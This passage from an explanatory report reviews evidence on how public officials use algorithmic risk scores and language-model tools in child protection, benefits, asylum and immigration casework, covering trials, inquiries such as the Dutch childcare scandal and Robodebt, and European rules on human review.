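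The benefit was also concentrated in difficult cases. Harm fell by about 0.10 standard deviations when the notes showed uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", and didn't fall otherwise. The pattern was similar for long discussions and for children who had recently been in hospital. This fits the explanation, but children in difficult cases also had more harm to prevent, so almost any improvement in decisions could have helped them most.

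### Black children with low scores

Among children with below-median scores, teams investigated about 69% of Black children and 27% of other children when they did not have the tool. With the tool, they investigated about 32% and 30%. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score made staff compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of with a stereotype.

The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23. Grimon and Mills found no significant change in their preregistered analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of dividing them at the median.

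They also report that the tool narrowed gaps in harm between Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children and other children by 55 to 82%, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper called them highly significant when taken together, because of an error in how the statistical software compared the groups.

### Would the tool have done better alone?

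The trial compared teams that had the tool with teams that didn't. Complementarity also requires teams with the tool to do better than the tool alone, but the trial couldn't test this because state law didn't allow the tool to decide alone. Under the law, staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history, and they can't investigate a family with a long history if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

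Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what the tool would have achieved if it had selected the 30% of children with the highest scores. They started from the control group, where teams had decided without it, and divided the children into four groups:

| | Tool would investigate | Tool would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the child's actual outcome | Assume the child would have been no worse off without a visit |
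| Team did not investigate | Subtract the harm that a visit might have prevented | Use the child's actual outcome |

Nobody knows how much harm a visit prevents, so the researchers tried a range of values. The assumption in the top right of the table favours the tool, because under it the tool can cancel the team's visits without hurting anybody. Even so, for realistic values, teams with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone.

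However, that difference could be due to chance. *Better Together?* concludes that humans with algorithms outperformed either on its own, but the experiment tested only the comparison with humans alone. The comparison with the algorithm alone comes from a calculation that couldn't clearly separate the two. The calculation also assumes that a visit prevents the same amount of harm for every child, unless the child had less harm than that to prevent. Yet the explanation for the trial's success depends on some children benefiting more than others.

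A better tool might also change the answer. Grimon and Mills imagined a perfect tool that selected for investigation the 30% of children who later suffered the most harm. It would do better than the teams if a visit prevented more than half a standard deviation of harm. No agency can build such a tool, but the comparison shows that teams using the present one still missed children they could have helped.

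The other calculation concerned whether the county should have forced teams to investigate the highest scores, as Allegheny does by default. Among children who scored 20 but whose families received no visit, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams could not see the score and about 0.1 when they could. A mandatory rule could therefore have reached many endangered children when teams had no score, but fewer once they could see it. This comparison, too, is significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.070).

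Following the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated. Grimon and Mills found no sign that these extra investigations would have prevented more harm.

### Artificing that a log would miss

The teams' notes show that they usually looked at the scores, and the hospital records suggest that children were safer as a result. An analyst with only the county's log would probably conclude that staff ignored the tool, because teams investigated about the same share of families at every score, and this barely changed when they could see the scores.

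This looks like the artificing that Snow found to be common in interviews, but here teams did it and the outcomes were measured. A team that sees a score of 19, asks who has custody and changes its mind has combined the tool's output with its own judgement. If the overall benefit is real, the judgement that teams contributed was on balance more expert than biased, though both may have been common.

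Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any score, whatever its value, led teams to think about the family's history. In that case the tool would have worked as a reminder, and teams wouldn't have needed to combine its advice with their own judgement. An agency could test this by giving some teams a plain summary of each family's history with no score. If children in those cases did as well as children whose teams saw a score, the agency wouldn't need the prediction.

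### Trials that found less

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, studied a similar tool in another child-protection agency. Grimon and Mills, summarising a 2022 version of the work, report that teams spent slightly less time on discussion and somewhat changed how often they investigated. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and it was too small to show whether children were better off.

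Its design made this harder because it randomised which teams had the tool on which days, so a family could fall into a different group each time somebody reported it. If a family had three calls, each with an even chance of reaching a team with the tool, the chance that no team ever saw its score was one in eight. A year later, few families with several calls would have belonged to a true control group. Keeping each household in one group, as in Colorado, avoids this problem.

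*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a Swiss trial of a statistical system meant to help employment caseworkers choose programmes for unemployed people. The sample was 35,390 jobseekers, according to J-PAL's *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*. In several offices, a random half of the caseworkers had access to the system. All the caseworkers kept full discretion, and those with access largely ignored the system.

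That is the clearest case of algorithm aversion in these trials, if the advice was good. The trial couldn't establish whether it was, because hardly anyone followed the advice and its effect on clients' later employment therefore couldn't be measured. The Swiss system advised caseworkers on the main decision in their job, whereas the Colorado score gave teams information and left them to decide what it implied. This may be one reason the two tools were received differently, though the trials also differ in country, decade and type of work.

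Imai and colleagues (2023) analysed a trial that randomised whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score for people awaiting trial. Seeing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on the defendants' later behaviour. Only one judge took part, as Grimon and Mills point out, and the records from Kentucky show how much judges can differ. Ben-Michael, Imai and others later proposed a way to estimate limits on how well an algorithm would do alone, similar to the calculation for Colorado.

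### Showing one defensible score instead of another

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, asked whether it matters which score an expert sees. They worked with a selective American university that had stopped requiring admissions tests and wanted another signal to help its officers decide which applications needed attention. Knowingly giving some applicants a worse score would have been unethical, so they built two models that were about equally accurate, one trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two.

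Two models each gave applicants a score from 1 to 10, and the scores differed for 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose higher score was shown and 4.0% of those whose lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (p = 0.21). If officers had simply followed the score, the difference should also have grown steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, but it didn't.

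Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw had little effect on their decisions. Their data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But the university admits only 4% of these applicants, so one more percentage point would raise their chance of admission by a quarter. The experiment therefore shows that officers didn't follow the score mechanically, but the choice of model could still have made a practical difference.

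The result also has two possible explanations, which the design can't separate. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and an 8 as roughly the same, which would be sensible given how often two good models disagreed by that much. Either behaviour would look like aversion in a log.

This finding is compatible with the one from Colorado. Every applicant had a score, so the university experiment tested the effect of changing the score, not of having a tool. If Grimon and Mills had randomly shown teams either a 14 or a 17 for the same child, they might also have found no change in how often teams investigated. Children could still have benefited from the discussion that the score prompted.

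Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where software helped advisers decide which students to contact. As in Colorado, the people using the software didn't simply carry out its suggestions. The researchers there, Schechtman and colleagues, estimated that in about two-thirds of their interventions, advisers had plausibly used information the algorithm lacked.

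### Better than the person, or better than both?

The most general evidence on complementarity is less encouraging. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of many studies and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone.

Part of the conflict with Colorado arises because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose Joan decides 70 of 100 cases correctly on her own, the tool decides 80 correctly, and Joan using the tool decides 76 correctly. A trial that gives her the tool in half of her cases will show that it helps, because 76 is more than 70. In the meta-analysis, the same result would count as a loss, because 76 is less than 80. Green and Chen's volunteers likewise became more accurate with the risk score but remained less accurate than the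 score itself.

The comparisons an agency needs depend on what the law allows it to do. Colorado law doesn't allow the tool to decide alone, so the county needs to know whether its staff do better with the tool than without it. An agency that could legally automate a decision also needs to know whether its staff improve on the tool's own decisions.

Another difference is what the person knows. Green and Chen's volunteers saw almost nothing that the risk tool hadn't already used. The Colorado teams heard the allegation, which they knew the tool didn't use. When the trial ended, supervisors still remembered that the score summarised only the family's history. According to Grimon and Mills, Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest that people and AI work together best when the people have more expertise than the AI and know where their advantage lies.

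If Joan's score covered only the past, she could likewise add the teacher's allegation to it with less risk of counting the same information twice. The Allegheny staff had a harder task because their tool also used some details of the new report.

The studies may also disagree because they measure success differently. Experiments often score people on the outcome that the algorithm was trained to predict, which gives the algorithm an advantage. The Colorado tool predicted foster care, but Grimon and Mills judged the teams by hospital visits, so a team could do better than the tool by paying attention to something other than the risk of foster care. Officials often have such reasons for departing from a score. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges who received risk scores for sentencing were lenient to young defendants despite the defendants' high scores. By the tool's standard this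 leniency was an error, but a judge may believe that a young person deserves a lighter sentence whatever the risk.

Chance could also explain some of the conflict. Many combinations can work even when the average effect is below zero, and Colorado's may be one of them. But if most agencies saw no benefit, a few trials would still show one by chance, and a p-value of 0.046 isn't low enough to rule that out.

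Grimon and Mills suggest that designers should deliberately keep some information out of a tool, as long as it still predicts well, so that staff know they have something to contribute. This idea is still untested. A tool that also used the allegation might be more accurate on its own, but staff would then find it harder to tell what their own evidence added. A county could test which design protects more children by giving half of its teams a score based only on history and the other half a score that also used the allegation.

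## Tools that write text instead of scores

A language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. Public agencies use these models to answer staff's questions about policy, summarise files, and draft notes and assessments. Suppose Joan's agency gives her one. Her screen now shows four paragraphs instead of a score of 17. They record the teacher's call and summarise the family's old case notes.

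With the score, an analyst could at least check whether Joan's decision agreed with the number. A four-paragraph draft may contain 30 claims, and Joan might accept 28, correct one, and fail to notice that another is wrong. Nobody can calculate her weight on advice, because the draft isn't a number that she could move towards.

Checking is also harder. If the draft leaves out the child's flinch, nothing on the screen shows that it is missing, so Joan has to remember the call or go back to the source. She could make the same errors of omission as Skitka's students, but without the reliable gauges they had beside them.

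Once Joan signs the draft, the file contains a note in her name. Unless the agency keeps the tool's original draft and a record of her changes, nobody can tell later whether she considered every line of the draft, skimmed it, or wrote the whole note herself.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of these difficulties by using questions that each had one right answer. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps, the American benefit for buying groceries. One question was whether an older client on social security could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. She could, but a younger client without a disability couldn't. Many of the questions were hard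 because the researchers based them on mistakes that government staff often make.

The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work alone and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The chatbot was simulated, using suggestions that the researchers had generated beforehand with language models and that experts had checked for correctness. The researchers could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53% and 100% by changing how many wrong suggestions a caseworker saw.

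| Chatbot | Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31 | 49% |
| Weak | 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| Medium | 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| Strong | 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the weak chatbots helped on average. Caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80% of the time, then began to lag behind the chatbot's. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers working alone scored 22%. Those whose chatbot was always right scored 65%, so they still got about a third wrong with the right answer on the screen.

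Caseworkers with a strong chatbot did better than people working alone but worse than the chatbot would have done alone. This falls short of complementarity and matches the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

The same caseworkers also followed bad advice. For 35 of the questions, some participants saw a wrong suggestion, so the researchers could compare answers to the same questions with good advice, bad advice and none:

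| Share of answers that were right | Easy (4 questions) | Medium (11) | Hard (20) | All 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | 30% | 22% | 13% | 18.5% |
| No suggestion | 75% | 54% | 22% | 38% |
| Right suggestion | 85% | 79% | 68% | 73% |

Gosciak and colleagues emphasize the harm on easy questions, where they say wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though the published figures show a fall of 60%. The fall in percentage points was largest on easy questions partly because caseworkers' accuracy on them was higher to begin with.

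In a rough comparison based on the table, wrong suggestions swayed caseworkers almost as easily as right ones did. Without help, 62% of answers across all 35 questions were wrong and 38% were right. Right suggestions raised accuracy by 35 percentage points, which corrected about 56% of the wrong answers. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 19.5 points, which spoiled about 51% of the right ones.

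Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often they agreed with good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers also could not tell which kind they had. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Suppose a caseworker's chatbot is right on 36 of the 45 questions, and she accepts 70% of its suggestions without being able to tell good ones from bad. She accepts about 6 of the 9 wrong suggestions and rejects about 11 of the 36 right ones. Someone who studied only the wrong suggestions would diagnose automation bias, and someone who studied only the right ones would diagnose algorithm aversion. But she treats both kinds the same way, as Colin did when he overrode his tool at random.

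If a caseworker trusted the chatbot more, she would reject fewer of its correct answers but accept more of its wrong ones. Gosciak and colleagues suggest telling caseworkers how accurate the chatbot is overall, or having it quote the policy it relies on. An accuracy rate would help her decide how often to follow the chatbot, but not which answers to follow. A quotation could help her judge a particular answer, if she had time to read it. The researchers are now studying whether quotations make caseworkers more accurate.

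Some features of the design probably exaggerate the effects. The finding on easy questions comes from only four questions, which the researchers classed as easy after the experiment, using the unaided group's scores. A question was therefore more likely to count as easy if that group happened to do well on it, which makes the fall from a wrong suggestion look larger, though luck is unlikely to explain a fall of 45 points. Experts also picked the most plausible wrong suggestions and the most helpful right ones, so a typical chatbot's suggestions might have smaller effects, both good and bad.

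The researchers asked participants not to use Google or any other tool, so the experiment measured whether they could recognise a wrong answer, not whether they would look up the right one. In ordinary work they could open the policy manual, but they would also have to word the question themselves and judge a free-text reply without four or five options to compare. A real chatbot that the company Nava built for caseworkers in Los Angeles got 85% of the study's questions right in multiple-choice form but 76% in open form.

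These caseworkers also only advise applicants, on a dozen or more programmes. Government eligibility workers, who know the food-stamp rules better, decide who gets food stamps. They would probably score higher than 49% without suggestions. If so, correct suggestions would help them less, and incorrect ones could mislead them on more questions they would otherwise have got right.

The chatbot saved almost no time, since the median question took 37 seconds with it and 38 without. The researchers set its accuracy themselves, so better language models don't make the results out of date. An agency using a better model would be closer to the bottom row of the first table, where people ignore more good advice than bad.

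### Reading a long case file

Besides chatbots, agencies want software that can read files for them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a language model could read notes from a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The study tested only the model, so it shows what caseworkers would have to correct but not whether they would correct it.

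The agency worried that it stayed involved with some families for too long. Each family has a plan that lists activities, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The researchers gave the model Llama 3.1 one case note and one planned activity at a time. The model summarised the note, then answered yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on the activity. One of the researchers read the same 6,031 notes, which came from 100 cases, and also judged whether each showed progress, asking two colleagues at the agency about unclear ones.

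Moon and colleagues measured agreement between the model and the human reader with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 0 means two readers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.60 for cases that lasted up to 145 days, 0.40 for cases of 233 to 387 days, and 0.47 for the longest cases.

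Most of the errors made cases look better than they were. In the shortest cases, the model reported progress in 27% of the notes where the researcher saw none. In cases lasting 233 to 387 days, it did so in 47%. It tended to treat any mention of "support" or "safety" as progress towards a goal that contained the word. A manager who relied on it could think that a stalled case was progressing.

The longest cases also take the most time to check. In this sample, the shortest cases had about 21 notes each and the longest about 124. At roughly 240 words a note, the shortest come to about 5,000 words, or twenty minutes of reading, and the longest to about 30,000 words, or two hours. Joan would most want summaries of the longest files, but the model was less reliable on those, and she would be least likely to reread their notes.

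A larger model would probably avoid some of the errors, but the researchers chose a small one because it could run on local computers and keep the notes private. They had also removed people's names, so the model often couldn't tell which parent had done what. Some disagreements, though, were not caused by the software. Under one plan, the agency was to get separated parents working with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly did the mediating herself. The researchers' colleagues at the agency thought that managers might not count this as progress, but that it could count because caseworkers often build trust by going beyond their duties. If a summary reports only that there was progress, readers won't know that this is open to dispute.

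### Summaries for asylum decisions

The British Home Office used real cases to test a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Decision-makers have to read the interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, before they decide whether to grant protection. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that staff who received a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. Staff logged these times themselves.

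Reviewing a transcript appears to have taken about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The tool saves time only if decision-makers don't reread the whole transcript to check the summary. The designers left page references out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, so anyone who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript to check it.

Specialists checked every summary before decision-makers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. An audit of a sample of decisions then found that similar proportions were sound with and without the tool. This is reassuring about the summaries that passed the check, but it gives little idea of what would happen if the Home Office dropped the check and decision-makers had to find the faulty summaries themselves.

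The Home Office checked for over-reliance only by asking staff. None of the 11 users it interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. C1, the Allegheny screener, said much the same about a score, though it had changed one of C1's recommendations. The summaries probably had some influence, since 77% of the users who answered a survey said that the summary helped them understand the case quickly. Someone who understands a case through a summary has already relied on it, even if they don't think of that as part of deciding.

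Of the 60 staff in the first phase, 26 replied to the survey. About two-thirds of them wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% said it gave them the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but it doesn't report whether those users checked more carefully.

In a separate pilot, staff saved an average of 37 minutes a case by using a chatbot that finds and summarises policy notes on applicants' home countries. Of 39 staff surveyed, 79% were confident that the chatbot represented the notes accurately, but only 54% said they would go on using it. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly. The Home Office had limited the chatbot's functions to discourage over-reliance, and staff still had to open the full note before relying on it.

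A minister told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers can't use the summarising tool to decide a claim, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). That is formally correct, because a person makes every decision. But a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, points out that both tools create new text for the decision-maker to consider instead of just organising the sources. A person can decide a claim without ever seeing information that the summary left out. The applicant might notice the omission, but SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* states that the Home Office doesn't tell applicants when it uses the tools in their cases.

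### Notes of a conversation

Social workers increasingly use software that records a conversation, transcribes it, and drafts a case note or an assessment. They can check the draft against the transcript. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found 85 local authorities using such tools in social care.

For that research, the institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used the tools, along with senior staff who had bought or evaluated them (Browne Jacobson, *AI transcription in social work records*, 2026). In one case, a summary included suicidal thoughts that the person had not expressed. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE explains in Hilborne's *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (2026) that when the sound is poor or there is a long silence, the language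 model fills the gap with something plausible. This makes both readable text and inventions more likely. A garbled sentence would at least alert the social worker to a problem.

Much therefore depends on how carefully social workers check the drafts. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and Prejudice*, warns of potentially serious consequences if they don't review them properly. The institute's report, which Parker quotes, found that social workers accept full responsibility for the tools but disagree widely about how reliable they are. Interviews can't establish how well the checking works, because people can describe only the errors they noticed. A social worker who has never found an invented detail may have an accurate tool or may not be reading closely.

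Once the recording is deleted, nobody can check the note against what was said. Lefley says that some tools delete the recording within 30 days as standard. Beam, which supplies one of them, tells the public that the organisation using the tool sets the period, normally 30 to 60 days and sometimes longer. If a mother says three months later that she never mentioned suicide, Joan may have only the note and her memory, and by then she may remember the note better than the conversation. The problem also extends to court documents. A lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026) acknowledges that these frequently contain AI-generated text, some of it from social workers' transcription tools.

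Agencies have mostly measured how much time the tools save. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that, with an AI tool, social workers in Swindon wrote up an assessment in an hour and a half instead of four hours, and the assessment conversation took 30 minutes instead of an hour and a half. The faster write-up could be entirely a gain if the notes are as good as before. The shorter conversation is harder to interpret, because it may mean less typing and repetition, or may give the client less chance to mention something important. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the records.

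A small trial in South Korea suggests that people do find an AI tool's mistakes when they have to re-enter its text. *Making Visible, Making Invisible* describes four social workers who used an AI note-taker for two weeks while visiting older people at home. They corrected its errors when they re-entered the notes into their existing record system. The re-entry may have worked like the forced pauses in earlier experiments, by making them read each line again. Connecting the note-taker directly to the agency's records would save more time but remove this check.

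The recordings and the tool's citations also gained a kind of authority in the trial, which complicates the case for adding references to the Home Office's summaries. References make it easier for a careful reader to check a claim, but they may also make it look as though somebody has already checked it.

Members of the public also seem to care whether officials check what the AI writes. In a survey experiment presented by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, researchers randomly assigned 1,127 carers to read about a social worker who took notes by hand, used an AI summary and checked it, or used one without checking it. Carers were fairly content with the AI summary if the social worker checked it, and strongly disliked it if not. Carers read only that the check had happened, though, and might have answered differently if they had read that it took two minutes.

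### Whether the three ways of use still apply

When a chatbot answers one question, an official can still ignore the answer, defer to it or combine it with their own judgement, and an experiment can measure the results. For a longer draft, these terms apply to each claim separately. In one minute, Joan might delete one sentence, rewrite another and leave a third unread. Snow's term "artificing" would describe her use of the draft as a whole, but it would also describe what someone did if they corrected only the spelling.

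The terms "ignoring", "deferring" and "combining" leave out what happens before the software gives advice. A caseworker first decides whether to ask a chatbot and how to word the question. If she asks whether a client can deduct travel costs but doesn't mention the client's age, the chatbot may give an answer that is right for a client of a different age. She could then follow the answer, or check it against the policy for the case she described, and still mislead her client.

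Other people may later rely on the text without knowing that software wrote it. A colleague who takes over the family's case will read the note as Joan's own account. If the software invented suicidal thoughts, the colleague may act on them out of trust in Joan. That response is neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias as psychologists have studied them. A risk tool that uses case notes could also include the invented thoughts when it calculates the family's next score.

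Surveys of how many staff use these tools don't show how carefully staff check the drafts. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, based on research from 2025, describes use as increasing every day, but a social worker who rewrites every draft and one who signs them unread both count as users. An agency could see what staff changed by keeping each draft and comparing it with the signed version, although staff may have left a draft unchanged either because it was accurate or because they hadn't read it.

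To tell these apart, the agency could plant known errors in some of the drafts from closed cases and ask staff to check all the drafts against the original recordings or files. Some of the errors should be omissions, which are harder to notice than invented sentences. Some drafts should contain no errors, because the caseworkers in Los Angeles rejected right answers as well as accepting wrong ones.

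## Inquiries into harm and the rules on human review

People who investigate a scandal can often obtain manuals, letters and procedures that agencies rarely show to academic researchers. Such documents from the Netherlands, Australia and Britain suggest that an organisation can produce the same results as if its officials deferred to the software, even if none of them trusts it too much.

### What the Dutch reviewers could see and change

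From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to choose which claims for childcare and rent benefits staff should check. Each month, before payments went out, the model scored draft decisions for the risk that they contained a mistake. Staff then reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model picked only new claims and changes to existing ones. Between 2014 and 2019, staff reviewed the claims of about 79,000 people.

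The people selected differed from other claimants. A Dutch government annex, *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, shows that 23% of the selected group had a partner, against 86% of the comparison group. The selected group's social-assistance income was €1,172, against €123 for the comparison group. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model also used "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" as a risk factor, which gave people without Dutch nationality higher scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory.

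The officials who reviewed these files received no information about why the model had given a high score, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Suppose Pieter, one of the reviewers, opens a single mother's file. He knows that the model gave it a high score, but not whether the reason is her income, a change in her childcare hours or her nationality. Because he doesn't know which entry to check, he has to look for anything that might be wrong.

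Pieter, not the model, decided whether a parent was entitled to the benefit. He could ask for documents, then approve the claim, change the amount or stop the benefit. But until the end of 2019 the agency applied the law strictly. If some information was missing, or a parent had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution, he could stop her childcare benefit and demand the money back. Amnesty International cites a missing signature as another small error with severe consequences.

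He also couldn't undo the effects of selection on parents. New claimants got no money until somebody dealt with their files. Under the agency's procedure, people who had reported a change kept receiving the old amount in the meantime, although Amnesty writes more broadly that benefits were suspended for parents the system selected.

Two other organisational problems made a review less likely to end in the parent's favour. The tax authorities had to show that their fraud detection paid for itself, which put pressure on them to recover money whether or not the accusation was correct. They also often gave no answer when parents asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, so parents didn't know what to send to clear up even a simple mistake.

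This can happen even if Pieter is not prejudiced and does not trust the model. Suppose there are 10,000 Dutch parents and 10,000 parents of other nationalities, and 10% of each group have made a small mistake. The model sends reviewers 200 files from the Dutch group and 1,000 from the other. The reviewers apply the same rules to every file and find 20 mistakes in the first batch and 100 in the second. Parents without Dutch nationality are then five times as likely to lose their benefit, though both groups made mistakes at the same rate.

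The reviewers couldn't have noticed this disparity from the files in front of them, because it appears only when somebody compares the people selected with everyone else. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that civil servants were wary of algorithmic advice just after the scandal brought down the government. But wariness alone would have done little to help the parents in this example, because the damage came from which people were selected and from the rules on small mistakes.

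The agency's staff also systematically shared risk scores or parts of the model with a separate screening team and used them to choose addresses for joint inspections. People who receive a score designed to order a queue can easily treat it as evidence against someone if they don't know how limited it is.

To measure how much the reviewers deferred, in the psychologists' sense, one would need to know how often they cleared flagged files and how often they would have cleared the same files without a flag. Amnesty attributes only part of the harm in the scandal to the model. It also points to harsh rules, rigid readings of the law, and a failure to act on warnings.

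### A scheme with nobody left to defer

In Australia the government removed most of the human review. From 2015 to 2019 it used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. The software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the government used the average to calculate a debt.

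Suppose Ruby earned nothing for 13 fortnights and claimed a benefit, then found a job that paid $1,500 a fortnight and stopped claiming. She earned $19,500 over the year, an average of $750 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above $150. The software uses her average income to calculate that she was overpaid $300 in each of the 13 fortnights and owes $3,900, although she owes nothing because she had no income while claiming.

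Before Robodebt, compliance staff looked into such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for records. Under the automated version, which began in 2016, Ruby received a notice and had to find the payslips. Amnesty International says wrong debts were issued indiscriminately to people who were already vulnerable. The royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

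Automation bias can't explain the Robodebt errors, because there was usually no official for the software to influence. The scheme is closer to what Bovens and Zouridis called a system-level bureaucracy, in which officials consider a case only if the citizen objects. In effect, Ruby had to review the software's output herself. She knew when she had started work, a date the software didn't have, but she might have to find payslips from several years earlier, and she had no authority to cancel the debt.

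Human review would probably have helped more in Australia than in the Netherlands. An official who opened Ruby's file and called her employer would have seen that the average was wrong, and after a few such calls would have suspected that the method was wrong too. Pieter could have read hundreds of files just as carefully without learning that the Dutch model disadvantaged foreigners.

### A tool that is easier to accept than to reject

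The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration case a caseworker should deal with next and what action to consider. It applies rules that people have written. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. In *Automating the hostile environment*, it reports that officials must give an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with heavy targets and backlogs will be tempted to approve recommendations without much thought.

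The Home Office gave a different account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that there are no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject, and that it encourages staff to reject any they think inappropriate. It said that accepting a recommendation doesn't carry it out, since the caseworker still has to enter the action in another system, and that the tool doesn't recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on bail.

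These accounts of the explanations are compatible, because an agency can encourage its staff to reject bad advice and still make them do more work when they reject it. In its reply, the Home Office neither confirms nor denies that only rejections need an explanation, so the claim rests on Privacy International's reading of the department's training material, parts of which remain secret. The claim is specific and plausible, but it comes from an opponent of the tool. The ICO accepted the Home Office's general description, but it was ruling on whether the department could keep details of the tool secret and wasn't auditing how caseworkers used it.

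Privacy International later complained to the regulator about two Home Office algorithms, including IPIC. According to a statement on behalf of affected migrants, which Privacy International published with the complaint, officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. This would be expected if the system doesn't prompt officials for reasons, and it doesn't show that they had none.

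Even a small difference in effort can matter. Suppose that accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one each cost a caseworker ten minutes of extra work later. If both choices are equally easy to record, she saves time by rejecting any recommendation that is more likely to be wrong than right. Now suppose that a rejection also takes four minutes to explain. If p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, she saves time by rejecting it only when:

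10p > 10(1 − p) + 4

This is true when p is above 70%. So she would accept a recommendation she thought was 60% likely to be wrong, even though she neither trusts the tool nor fears blame. The figures are invented, and a conscientious caseworker won't count minutes like this when someone's liberty is at stake. But she may make dozens of less serious choices in a day.

Allegheny County similarly requires supervisors to explain in writing why they are dropping a case with a mandatory flag. The extra work pushes staff there towards visiting a child who may be in danger. At the Home Office, it may push officials towards enforcement action against a migrant, so the same design could cause a different kind of harm.

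### What inquiries can't establish

Inquiries usually begin because something has gone badly wrong. Suppose 100 agencies use risk scores and give their reviewers too little time, and five of them cause a scandal. Investigators would find rushed reviews in all five and might reasonably blame the haste. But the other 95 rushed their reviews too, so haste alone can't explain why these five failed. Nobody holds an inquiry into the 95, and some of them may be doing serious harm that has gone unnoticed.

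Hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Investigators who know a scheme was unlawful can search the files for the email in which somebody said so. They seldom search for the warnings managers received about schemes that turned out well, and without those it is hard to say how unreasonable it was to ignore the warning in this case. The officials who give evidence also know their careers may depend on it. An official who willingly followed a flag has a motive to say she had no choice, and the manager who wrote the procedure has one to say staff were always free to disagree.

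Inquiries are good evidence about rules, forms and chains of command, because people wrote these down at the time. They are much weaker evidence about what reviewers were thinking, and they don't estimate how common such failures are.

### What European law requires of the human

The main European rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, people must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision, and get a human to intervene.

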